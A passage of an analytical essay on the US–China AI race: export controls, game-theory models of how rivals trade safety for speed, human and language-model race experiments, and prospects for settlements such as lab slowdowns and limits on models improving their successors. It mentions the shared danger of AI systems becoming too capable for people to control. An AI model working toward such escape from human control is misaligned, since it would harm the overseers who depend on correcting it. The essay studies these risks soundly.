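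The US government responded with threats and then with controls. On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for Chinese firms that secretly copied American models on an industrial scale. The Entity List is a register of foreign organisations that American companies generally can't supply without a licence. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* also reports that American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. In September President Trump said that whoever wins the AI race wins, and refused to slow down because China might overtake the US, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

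On 19 November a new rule took effect for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some of these data centres must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, had already missed its November date, and one source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

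In this episode too, people lowered their estimates of the present lead, at least for the summer, and became more willing to race. Nobody quoted here gave a figure for the chance of winning before and after. As well as revising its estimate of its odds, Washington tried to improve them with new controls, as Russia tried to improve its own after its defeat near Kharkiv. Later benchmark results therefore reflect both the new controls and the rivals' earlier strength.

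The Chinese companies haven't given up either. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether these systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

### Corrected overconfidence or fear of losing?

A leader that races harder after a rival's success may have discovered that it was too confident, or it may have become more afraid of losing without changing its estimate of the odds. Qian thinks fear explains much of the American reaction, because people anxious about losing to China overreact to evidence that seems to confirm their worry. For instance, they cite well-known researchers who went home to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

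Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead before it slowed down, but none could say clearly how far ahead would be enough. If no lead is enough, better measurements of the lead will not make anyone less willing to race.

Other evidence could distinguish the two explanations, but higher spending can't, because the leader in the contest example also spent more after correcting its overconfidence.

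| What to look at | If people were overconfident | If people were afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Their estimate before the release | They had claimed a larger lead than the tests supported | They already thought the rival was close, or had no estimate |
| Their reaction when the rival falls back | They raise their estimate again | They stay alarmed |
| The size of the change | It matches the strength of the evidence | It depends on how dramatic the release was |
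| Their chance of winning | It falls | It need not change |

Schmidt mostly fits the first explanation. He had claimed too large a lead, and by December 2025 he was warning that China might fall behind for lack of funding, according to Chang in *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*. Someone driven only by fear would probably not have changed direction.

Washington's reaction looks more like fear. Anthropic called for tighter export controls to extend the American lead just before K3 came out (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*), so K3 cannot be the reason for that request. K3 soon slipped down the rankings, but the administration still tightened its rules in November. However, a rule takes time to write, and Tom's Hardware connects this one to a scandal over Nvidia and the data-centre company Megaspeed. Officials who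 believe controls create the lead also have good reason to keep them when the lead grows.

Researchers could separate the explanations better by surveying the same people before and after each major release, asking how many months ahead the leader is, how likely it is to be ahead in 2030, and how much more it should spend. If people lowered their estimate of the leader's chances and called for more spending, they would be behaving like the leader in the contest example. If they called for more spending but left that estimate unchanged, fear would be the more likely reason.

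The survey would also need Chinese respondents, because mutual optimism does not fall if one side's expectations rise as much as the other's drop. Suppose that after a strong Chinese release, Americans lower their estimate of their country's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, while Chinese respondents raise theirs from 40% to 60%. The two estimates still add up to 120%.

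## Does learning the size of the gap make a race safer or more dangerous?

Rivals in a race can lose more than the prize. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some Manhattan Project physicists still worried about it when they tested the first bomb in 1945. Developers of powerful AI may face a similar choice between taking more care and finishing first, and what they learn about a rival can change how much care they take.

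*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build AI. Each team gives up some speed to make its technology safer, and the fastest team wins for certain. If the teams are hostile enough, the race is more dangerous when they know each other's capability than when each knows only its own.

### Trading safety for speed

In the two-team version, teams A and B each start with a capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher performance wins and uses the technology. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would hurt both teams equally, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster.

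Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, a measure of how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1, hardly better than a disaster. Enmity can be high because the rivals hate each other, or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser.

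Suppose that enmity is 0.9 and that A and B both know A's capability is 0.45 higher than B's. B can overtake A by cutting its own safety. B's expected payoff is its own safety level if it wins and a tenth of A's safety level if A wins, so B is willing to cut its safety down to a tenth of A's. A keeps as much safety as it can without letting B overtake it, so A's safety exceeds B's by its whole lead of 0.45. Both conditions hold when A's safety level is 0.5 and B's is 0.05.

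The same reasoning gives a general rule. The leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, and it stops rising once it reaches 1.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0.1 | 0% |

Two rivals who know they are evenly matched give up all safety, although both would be better off if both were careful. Lower enmity makes the same gap less dangerous. At an enmity of 0.3, a gap of 0.09 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.3, and a gap of 0.3 would allow full safety.

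### Who knows what

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise this model to races in which the better performer usually wins but can lose by chance. They assume that each state's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely, and compare three information settings. In the unknown setting, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the private setting, each knows only its own. In the public setting, each knows both.

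In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where the best performer always wins, a state in the private setting chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by (1 + enmity). A strong state can be careful because it is probably ahead, while a weak one has to cut corners to have much chance of winning. Because the leader's choice doesn't depend on its rival's capability, it takes the same risk however far behind the rival is. The table compares the private and public settings for an enmity of 0.9.

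| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.11 | 37% | 90% |
| 1.20 | 0.75 | 37% | 50% |
| 1.20 | 0.30 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.57 | 0.12 | 70% | 50% |

Telling the first two pairs the size of their gap makes their races more dangerous, because each leader learns that its rival is closer than it would have guessed. In the other two pairs, the leader learns that it is far enough ahead to be careful. At this level of enmity, disclosure lowers the risk only if the laggard has less than about 53% of the leader's capability, which is true of just over half of all possible pairs.

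Even when the best performer always wins, secrecy is not always safer. With a maximum capability of 1, the average risk is 63% with public information and 65% with private information. At a maximum of 1.44, it is about 49.5% in both settings, so the dangerous discoveries and the reassuring ones cancel out. At a maximum of 1.9, secrecy is safer, and the average risk is 33% with private information and 40% with public information.

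The unknown setting is the safest of the three in this example, with a risk of 20%. If a state doesn't know whether it is strong, cutting its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by only about seven percentage points, so it doesn't cut much. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this setting is always at least as safe as the private one. The result seems hard to use, because a state that is building a technology soon learns something about its own ability.

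The paper illustrates the other two settings with historical cases, including the missile gap and Sputnik. South Africa assembled its first nuclear bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990, but kept them secret, so it did not start a race. The stockpiles of most nuclear powers are public knowledge, so Argentina and Brazil, which could have built bombs, knew how far behind they were and did not try to catch up.

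These cases fit the model only loosely, because they mostly show how hard states raced, while the model is about which precautions states skip. Argentina and Brazil also had other reasons to stop, such as the threat of international retaliation.

### When a small lead counts for less

Decisiveness measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues write it as m and assume that A wins with probability

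1 / (1 + e^−m(kA − kB)),

where kA and kB are the two performances. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss whatever the rivals do. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the earlier examples.

The effect on safety is easiest to calculate for two rivals who know that they are exactly level. If one of them cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times the size of the cut. Winning instead of losing is worth enmity times the safety level, s. The cost is that in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its victory is now slightly less safe. Neither rival wants to cut further when

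(m/4) × enmity × s = 1/2,

so each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), or 1 if that is smaller. At an enmity of 0.9, this gives the following results.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety of two level rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

Two rivals can learn that they are evenly matched without giving up any safety if luck matters a great deal in the race, but they would lose most of that safety if luck mattered little.

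A little luck changes safety levels much less in the private setting than in the public one. In the private setting, each state cuts corners according to its own capability, so the two usually end up with different performances. When the better performer always wins, the winner is on average about 0.23 ahead, for an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. At a decisiveness of 20, a lead of that size still wins 99% of the time, so the states barely change their safety levels. In the public setting, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead, so the two performances are almost equal and a little luck can change who wins. Cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning much less, and both states quickly become more careful.

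As decisiveness falls, the risk therefore drops faster in the public setting than in the private one. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that, with the same enmity and maximum capability, public information is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The difference shrinks again in extremely decisive races and disappears in the limit, as in the 49.5% example.

In the unknown and private settings, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero. For the public setting, it has been proved only that risk is higher in the most decisive races than in the least decisive ones. In simulations of the public setting, risk rises steeply at first and then falls slightly once decisiveness passes about 20.

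Nobody can measure decisiveness directly, but it seems likely to rise as developers learn what it takes to build a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would require ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It spent far more to finish sooner and kept its results secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should share information about their capabilities early in a race, when the outcome is uncertain, and that secrecy may be safer near the end.

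These calculations assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If both sides test their systems during the race, the loser's mistakes matter too, and each side gains less from its own care. In the unknown setting, with the same enmity and range, the risk is 20% if only the winner's safety counts and 56% if both sides' safety counts equally. The paper's simulations of the public setting also show a higher risk when the loser's safety matters more. Counting both sides' safety probably suits AI better, since several companies run powerful systems long before anyone wins.

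### Laggards that gamble

In the model so far, a race is most dangerous when the two rivals learn that they are level. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a race can be more dangerous when one side is behind. In that paper's model, rivals can see each other's progress and choose when to use a technology that they don't yet fully understand.

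Each side's knowledge has three levels and has some chance of rising one level in every period. At the third level, a side has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. Before that, it can wait or use the most powerful version it can build. At the second level, it can also use a weaker version, which is safer because the side understands it better. An attempt may win the race, cause a disaster or fail, in which case the race goes on. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a side's payoff by its enmity, which is always less than 1.

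A simplified case shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose it has a 90% chance of losing if it waits, and enmity is 0.6, meaning that losing is 60% as bad for it as a disaster. Its expected loss from waiting is then 0.54. Suppose also that each attempt to use its technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 5% chance of winning the race, and that a laggard that gambles keeps trying until one of these happens. Disaster comes first two times in three, for an expected loss of 0.67, so the laggard prefers to wait. If each attempt has a 30% chance of winning, disaster comes first one time in four, for an expected loss of 0.25, so the laggard gambles.

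If enmity were 0.2, the laggard would lose only 0.18 by waiting and would not gamble even with the better technology. So it gambles only if it hates losing enough and its weaker technology is good enough to win. If a laggard in that position catches up, it can use a technology just as powerful as the one it would have gambled with, and better understand how to avoid a disaster. In these conditions a level race is safer than one with a clear leader.

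If either enmity or the weaker technology's performance is low, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up because both sides then have something worth using. If enmity and performance are both very low, neither side uses the technology until it has mastered it, and the risk is zero whether or not the rivals are level. The pattern also holds with more than two rivals, although some of those races are safest with two leaders and one laggard.

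If the laggard is willing to gamble, the leader may take more risks too, since winning quickly would end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The leader loses this reason to hurry if an accident harms only the side responsible, but Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold.

The two models disagree about level races partly because they treat a laggard's disadvantage differently. In the first model, a laggard that gives up safety gains as much speed as a leader would. In the second, a laggard that tries to match the leader's weaker technology runs a greater risk because it understands the technology less well. The second assumption seems more realistic for a technology that its makers are still learning to control. But the second model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't show how close a laggard has to get before it becomes careful.

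### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each person ran a company that was competing with the other's to develop a technology. In every round, each chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and earned them more right away. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

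The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, while each round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 points. The winner then risked losing everything, and this risk grew with the share of unsafe steps they had taken, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had taken unsafe steps in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

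Before collecting data, the researchers registered two hypotheses. They expected players to be safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and they expected players' attitude to risk, measured by their choice of bet in a separate task, to affect how often they took unsafe steps. Neither hypothesis held. Players chose unsafe steps 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of bet barely predicted how often they did so. Under the 10% cap, which the researchers added later, players chose unsafe steps 64% of the time.

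The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players copied unsafe choices. For a player who had just taken a safe step and was otherwise equally likely to choose either option, a rival's unsafe step raised the chance of an unsafe reply from 50% to about 65%.

The evidence on position is much weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, being a full step further ahead lowered a given player's chance of choosing an unsafe step from 50% to about 43%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without each player's first choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just taken an unsafe step while their rival played safe, being further ahead made another unsafe step slightly more likely. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these situations, leaders were, if anything, a little less safe.

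Unsafe steps also put players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of leading from the habits that produced the lead. The analysis explains little of the variation between choices, scoring 0.04 on a standard measure of fit where 0.2 or more would be excellent. Even the copying effect is less certain than it looks. It was less than half as large (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others overall.

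The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, is therefore stronger than its evidence. The experiment also can't show what happens when rivals learn the size of the gap, because every player could see both companies' progress throughout. A test would need some pairs who can see the gap and some who can't. Because an accident hurt only the winner, players also had no reason to fear their rival's carelessness, a concern that matters a great deal in the models.

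In the models, a state learns how capable its rival is and infers from that how careful the rival will be. Real rivals may pay more attention to what the other side does than to how capable it is. If people respond to carelessness by becoming less careful themselves, news that a rival has skipped a safety test could be more dangerous than news that it has caught up.

### Language models in the same race

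Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game in pairs. The share of unsafe steps in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Most of the models played in one or two characteristic ways, while people's play varied much more.

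The models did not respond consistently to their position either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe steps 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, as one would expect if it feared falling behind. When the researchers told it to act as an executive with a strong taste for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe steps 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose unsafe steps about 85% of the time whatever its position, unless it was given such a role.

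Models that take many unsafe steps tend to end up in front, as the human players did, so the reversal may not mean that leading makes a model reckless. The instructions had a much larger effect than position. In the models tested this way, moving from the most cautious role to the boldest raised the share of unsafe steps by 50 to 98 percentage points.

A language model may also lose track of the race. Pham and colleagues checked this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the current state of the race from the record only 37% of the time and the state after the next move only 22%. A player can't respond sensibly to a gap it has miscalculated. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory, and they did not check the seven larger models in the same way. The results provide little evidence about how companies run by people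 would behave.

### When a correction calms a race

In the war examples, correcting mutual optimism always helped, because each side then demanded less. In a race, correcting it can do harm, because a side that believes it is comfortably ahead can be careful and still expect to win. Suppose again that enmity is 0.9 and the better performer always wins, and that each side assumes its rival sees the gap as it does.

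First, suppose that A and B each believe they are ahead by 0.45, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. A is in fact ahead, but only by 0.09. A wins, with a 50% risk of disaster. If they learn the true gap before they choose, A cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%, which means their shared overconfidence had made the race safer.

Now suppose A and B each believe they are ahead, A by 0.9 and B by 0.09. A chooses full safety and B chooses a safety level of 0.1. In fact, A is ahead by 0.45. Because A has given up so much speed, B overtakes it and wins, with a 90% risk of disaster. If both learn the true gap, A cuts its safety to 0.5 and wins, and the risk falls to 50%.

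Learning the true gap makes the second race safer because the gap is larger than the lead the winner had imagined. When both sides believe they are ahead, learning the truth can make the race safer only if the laggard would otherwise have won by cutting corners while the real leader relaxed. If the leader was going to win anyway, learning the truth can only make it less careful.

A leader that wrongly believes its rival has caught up, however, gives up safety unnecessarily, so learning the truth lets it slow down. Britain overrated Germany in this way during the naval scare of 1909, as the United States did the Soviet Union during the missile gap fears of 1960.

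This result can change in two cases. If decisiveness is low, learning that the race is close does little harm, because a small lead is not worth much sacrifice. If the laggard already has a technology good enough to gamble on, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues, learning that it is far behind may lead it to take reckless risks instead of giving up.

Correcting overoptimism therefore makes a race safer when the gap it reveals is wide compared with how much the rivals mind losing, and when the laggard has little to gain from a gamble. In AI, the corrections of 2024 to 2026 mostly revealed a narrower gap, as Americans who had thought their lead was years long learned that it was closer to months. Whether that made the race more dangerous depends largely on how much the rivals think a few months are worth. Eric Schmidt said that a lead of a few months could grow into a profound advantage.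 That describes a highly decisive race, in which learning that the gap is small adds the most danger.

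## Could AI rivals settle before a decisive outcome?

In the war models, fighting ends once the two sides agree about the odds, because there is then a settlement that both prefer to more fighting. AI rivals would also need something to share, terms that neither side would later break, enough time to agree on them, and a reason for the leader to stop.

### Something to share

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that rival powers can find arrangements that benefit all of them. He expects advanced AI to greatly expand what any society can build. If so, a guaranteed share of the gains could be worth more than a gamble on winning them all.

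Drexler puts no numbers on this, but a simple example shows when it holds. Suppose that every doubling of its wealth is worth the same to a country. A puts its chance of winning the race at 70% and B puts its own at 60%. The winner keeps all the new wealth, and the loser keeps what it has now. Racing costs nothing. These are the smallest guaranteed shares that each side would accept instead of racing:

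| New wealth, compared with what each side has now | A's demand | B's demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 62% | 52% | 114% |
| 10 times as much | 44% | 32% | 76% |
| 100 times as much | 24% | 15% | 39% |

In the last row, winning would double A's wealth about 6.7 times. A 70% chance of winning is worth 4.7 doublings to A, the same as a guaranteed 24% share of the prize. The rivals are as over-optimistic as before, but the larger prize leaves plenty of room for a deal.

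Caution alone doesn't produce this result, because under the square-root rule used earlier, A would demand 49% and B 36% however large the prize was. Drexler's argument therefore holds only if countries lose interest in extra wealth fairly quickly as they get richer. Even then, too much optimism can prevent a settlement. If the new wealth is 100 times the present amount, two equally confident rivals can settle only if each puts its chance of winning at no more than about 85%.

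The main objection is that the rivals both want to lead, and only one can. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December 2026 that the United States was not trying to strangle China and was open to some kind of deal. But according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), he also insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the region, which can't favor both countries at once.

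Suppose each side also values leading, and values a deal that leaves neither ahead half as much. If leading is worth as much to each side as the whole hundredfold gain in wealth, A demands 63% of the new wealth and B demands 24%, so they can still settle. If leading is worth twice as much as that gain, A demands more than all the new wealth, and no deal is possible. So Drexler and his opponents disagree largely about how much governments value being ahead compared with being rich.

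Drexler mostly argues that nobody can count on winning. Experts disagree about what current AI systems can do, some research is secret, and systems that do well in tests often fail against a real opponent. Governments also don't know what their rivals know. In 2023 the United States discovered that a Chinese hacking operation, Volt Typhoon, had been inside its critical infrastructure for years. If both sides took this uncertainty seriously, they would lower their estimates of how likely they are to win, and a deal would be easier to reach.

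Drexler also thinks that removing the uncertainty could be dangerous. A nuclear power that saw itself losing might treat defeat as a threat to its existence. It could, for example, explode a nuclear weapon high above its rival's coast, which would destroy the electronics in data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. In the war models, clear evidence of weakness makes a side more willing to concede, but Drexler fears that it could make a side attack while it still can.

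### Terms that would hold

This fear is a form of the commitment problem. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead today may become a large one, and the leader will then have no reason to keep a deal based on the small lead.

Like the declining state in the earlier example, the laggard can foresee this and may prefer to race immediately, while it still has a fair chance of winning.

A deal therefore has to stop the lead from growing, and both sides have to be able to check this. They would need to know whether anyone was training a model above an agreed limit, and whether the leader was using unreleased models to improve their successors. Evidence about present strength isn't enough, because a benchmark score can show that a developer has a strong model but not that it has no stronger one.

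Drexler suggests "structured transparency", in which each side proves it is keeping to a limit without revealing how its systems work. He thinks technical tests could do this for weapons. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors' software, and Drexler expects AI to make such software possible before AI transforms manufacturing. If he is wrong about the order, the tools for checking a deal may arrive too late.

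The rivals would also have to agree on what to measure. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the proposal would measure intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate the score differently, which makes their results hard to compare. American companies that broadly agree on the danger have not yet solved this problem, and two hostile governments would find it harder.

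### Enough time to act

Even if a workable deal exists, the rivals have to see evidence that the race is changing, believe it and agree on terms before the leader is too far ahead to catch. An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how little time they could have.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, measured by how long the laggard takes to make the same progress, and that a lead of 24 months would be decisive. In month 0 the leader's models start to speed up its research. The leader releases a model every four months, two months after finishing it, so the releases in months 4 and 8 show what it could do in months 2 and 6. Governments treat one surprising release as luck and act only after the second, in month 8. They then need six months to negotiate, so a settlement starts in month 14.

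| Leader's research speed, compared with the laggard's | When the lead reaches 24 months | Lead in month 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Month 36 | 13 months |
| 2 times | Month 18 | 20 months |
| 3 times | Month 9 | 34 months |
| 4 times | Month 6 | 48 months |

The settlement comes in time only if the leader's research is less than about 2.3 times as fast as the laggard's. If it is four times as fast, the race ends two months before the second release.

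Releasing models twice as often would help only a little. The settlement would start in month 12, soon enough if the leader is up to 2.5 times as fast as the laggard. If the governments had agreed on the terms and the checks in advance, they could settle in month 8, soon enough for a leader up to 3.25 times as fast. If the leader held each model back for four months instead of two, the release in month 4 would reveal nothing new. The settlement would then slip to month 18 and would come in time only if the leader were less than twice as fast.

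Copying gives the rivals more time to settle. If the laggard picks up half of the leader's extra speed by copying, the lead grows half as fast, and a settlement in month 14 is early enough as long as the leader's speed is no more than about 3.6 times normal. But nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive, or how much AI will speed up research.

### A reason for the leader to stop

A leader that expects to win may still refuse to settle. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a deal in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard stops racing.

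In the model, each side decides in every period whether to pay 1 for research, which may produce a discovery. Each discovery brings a steady income, which the two sides split if both have the discovery. Any discovery by the leading side may also be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research can cause accidents that hurt both sides.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

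In one numerical example, Stafford and Trager give each period of research a 40% chance of a discovery and each discovery a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. If only the leader does research, the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average. The winner then gains 1 in every later period, and the loser loses 4. Accidents lower each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 a period for every side doing research. A laggard that stops saves 1.25 a period. The leader saves 0.25 but gives up 0.45 a period, half the income, for each discovery it hands over.

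The size of the gap determines whether they can agree:

| Gap, in discoveries | Would the laggard accept? | Would the leader accept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, because it has a good chance of overtaking | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, because it will probably win anyway |

If the penalty for losing is only 1 a period, the leader refuses a deal at every gap, because it has too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier. Stafford and Trager also find that a large gap is enough to prevent a race when ordinary discoveries bring in little income, because a laggard far behind then has no reason to continue.

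A deal to share knowledge handles the commitment problem better than a payment would. If the leader paid the laggard to stop racing, the gap would grow until the leader no longer feared a race and stopped paying. The laggard would foresee this and race earlier. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

A settlement can also work in some cases where one side can't see what the other is doing. A laggard that does secret research still has to pay for it and risks an accident that would expose the cheating, so cheating may not be worthwhile. A leader that can hide its discoveries can promise to share them on a fixed schedule, but this deal can collapse even if nobody cheats, because an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share when the date arrives. Stafford and Trager add that large-scale cheating would require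 hiring and purchases that rivals could probably see. That argument is weaker if AI systems replace the extra researchers, though those systems would still need large data centres.

Information about a rival is also more useful in a long race than in the safety models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, where each side makes one choice and can't respond to the other. In a long race, each side can punish a rival that breaks a promise, but only if it finds out.

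Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a historical case. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but many other countries objected to a treaty that gave them nothing in return. The superpowers then revised it to guarantee access to civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

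It is unclear how much of this the treaty explains. Some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made them less likely to do so. American and Soviet protection of allies mattered too. The treaty is a poor precedent for a deal between near equals because the countries that gave up weapons were mostly well behind, while the two superpowers kept adding warheads to their missiles until the late 1980s. In the model, the laggard has to accept that the leader will win the race, and China may be too strong to accept that.

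American policy in 2026 has instead restricted what China can get. The closest it comes to sharing is letting Nvidia sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, under licence. China has promised no restraint in return, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says it has ordered few H200 chips because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. An American leader who agrees has little reason to offer a deal, and one who thinks China is about to catch up should expect China to refuse it.

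### Companies that want to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that this followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned about the threat to humanity.

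On 30 November Anthropic went further on its own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised not to use a new model that advances the frontier to improve later models for 14 days after training it. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

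Amodei also wants Congress to require tests by the government or licensed auditors, independent experts working inside the companies, and a longer wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. If a company trained a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of this work for about an eighth of that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out for half to three quarters. The company could still use its older models, so the wait would slow the growth of its lead without stopping it.

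These companies mostly cite the shared danger that AI systems could become too capable for people to control. They don't say that recent releases have taught them who is stronger. They treat their relative position as a condition for restraint. OpenAI said that its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose to faster ones.

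Critics suspect other motives. David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that a slower race would save the companies money, because each new generation of models costs more. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before its announcement. But opponents of a slowdown also have interests at stake. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the calls for one, and his company would sell fewer chips if it happened.

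The companies may also be unable to settle among themselves, because American law may treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Unlike the rivals in the war models, who only have to want a deal, AI companies may also need the government's permission.

The government has offered a voluntary accord rather than permission to slow down. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and no court can enforce it. None of these measures depends on which company is ahead or limits how far ahead it can get. The accord therefore deals with shared danger rather than relative strength, so it does not settle the competition between the companies.

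### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued such talks partly as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Of the reasons backers have given for the 2026 efforts, this is the closest to the one in the war models, because the talks themselves would provide evidence about the rival's strength. China could use the talks the same way, and each side would have a reason to reveal as little as possible.

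In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The next exchange on risks and benefits was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

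Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two sides wanted to protect themselves from possible risks and avoid misunderstandings. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing models before release, which suggests that they had not yet done so. He did not cite anything either side had learned about the other's strength as a reason for the dialogue.

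Later that month Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said that this would not affect the competition between the two countries. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement is more like a rule of war than a settlement. Two armies can agree to spare prisoners while they keep fighting, because both gain from the rule no matter who is winning.

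Such limited agreements may still affect the timing of a larger one. In the earlier example, having terms and checks ready saved six months, more than any change to the release schedule did. An incident channel and regular meetings could provide some of that preparation, even if neither government intends it.

### The case against slowing down

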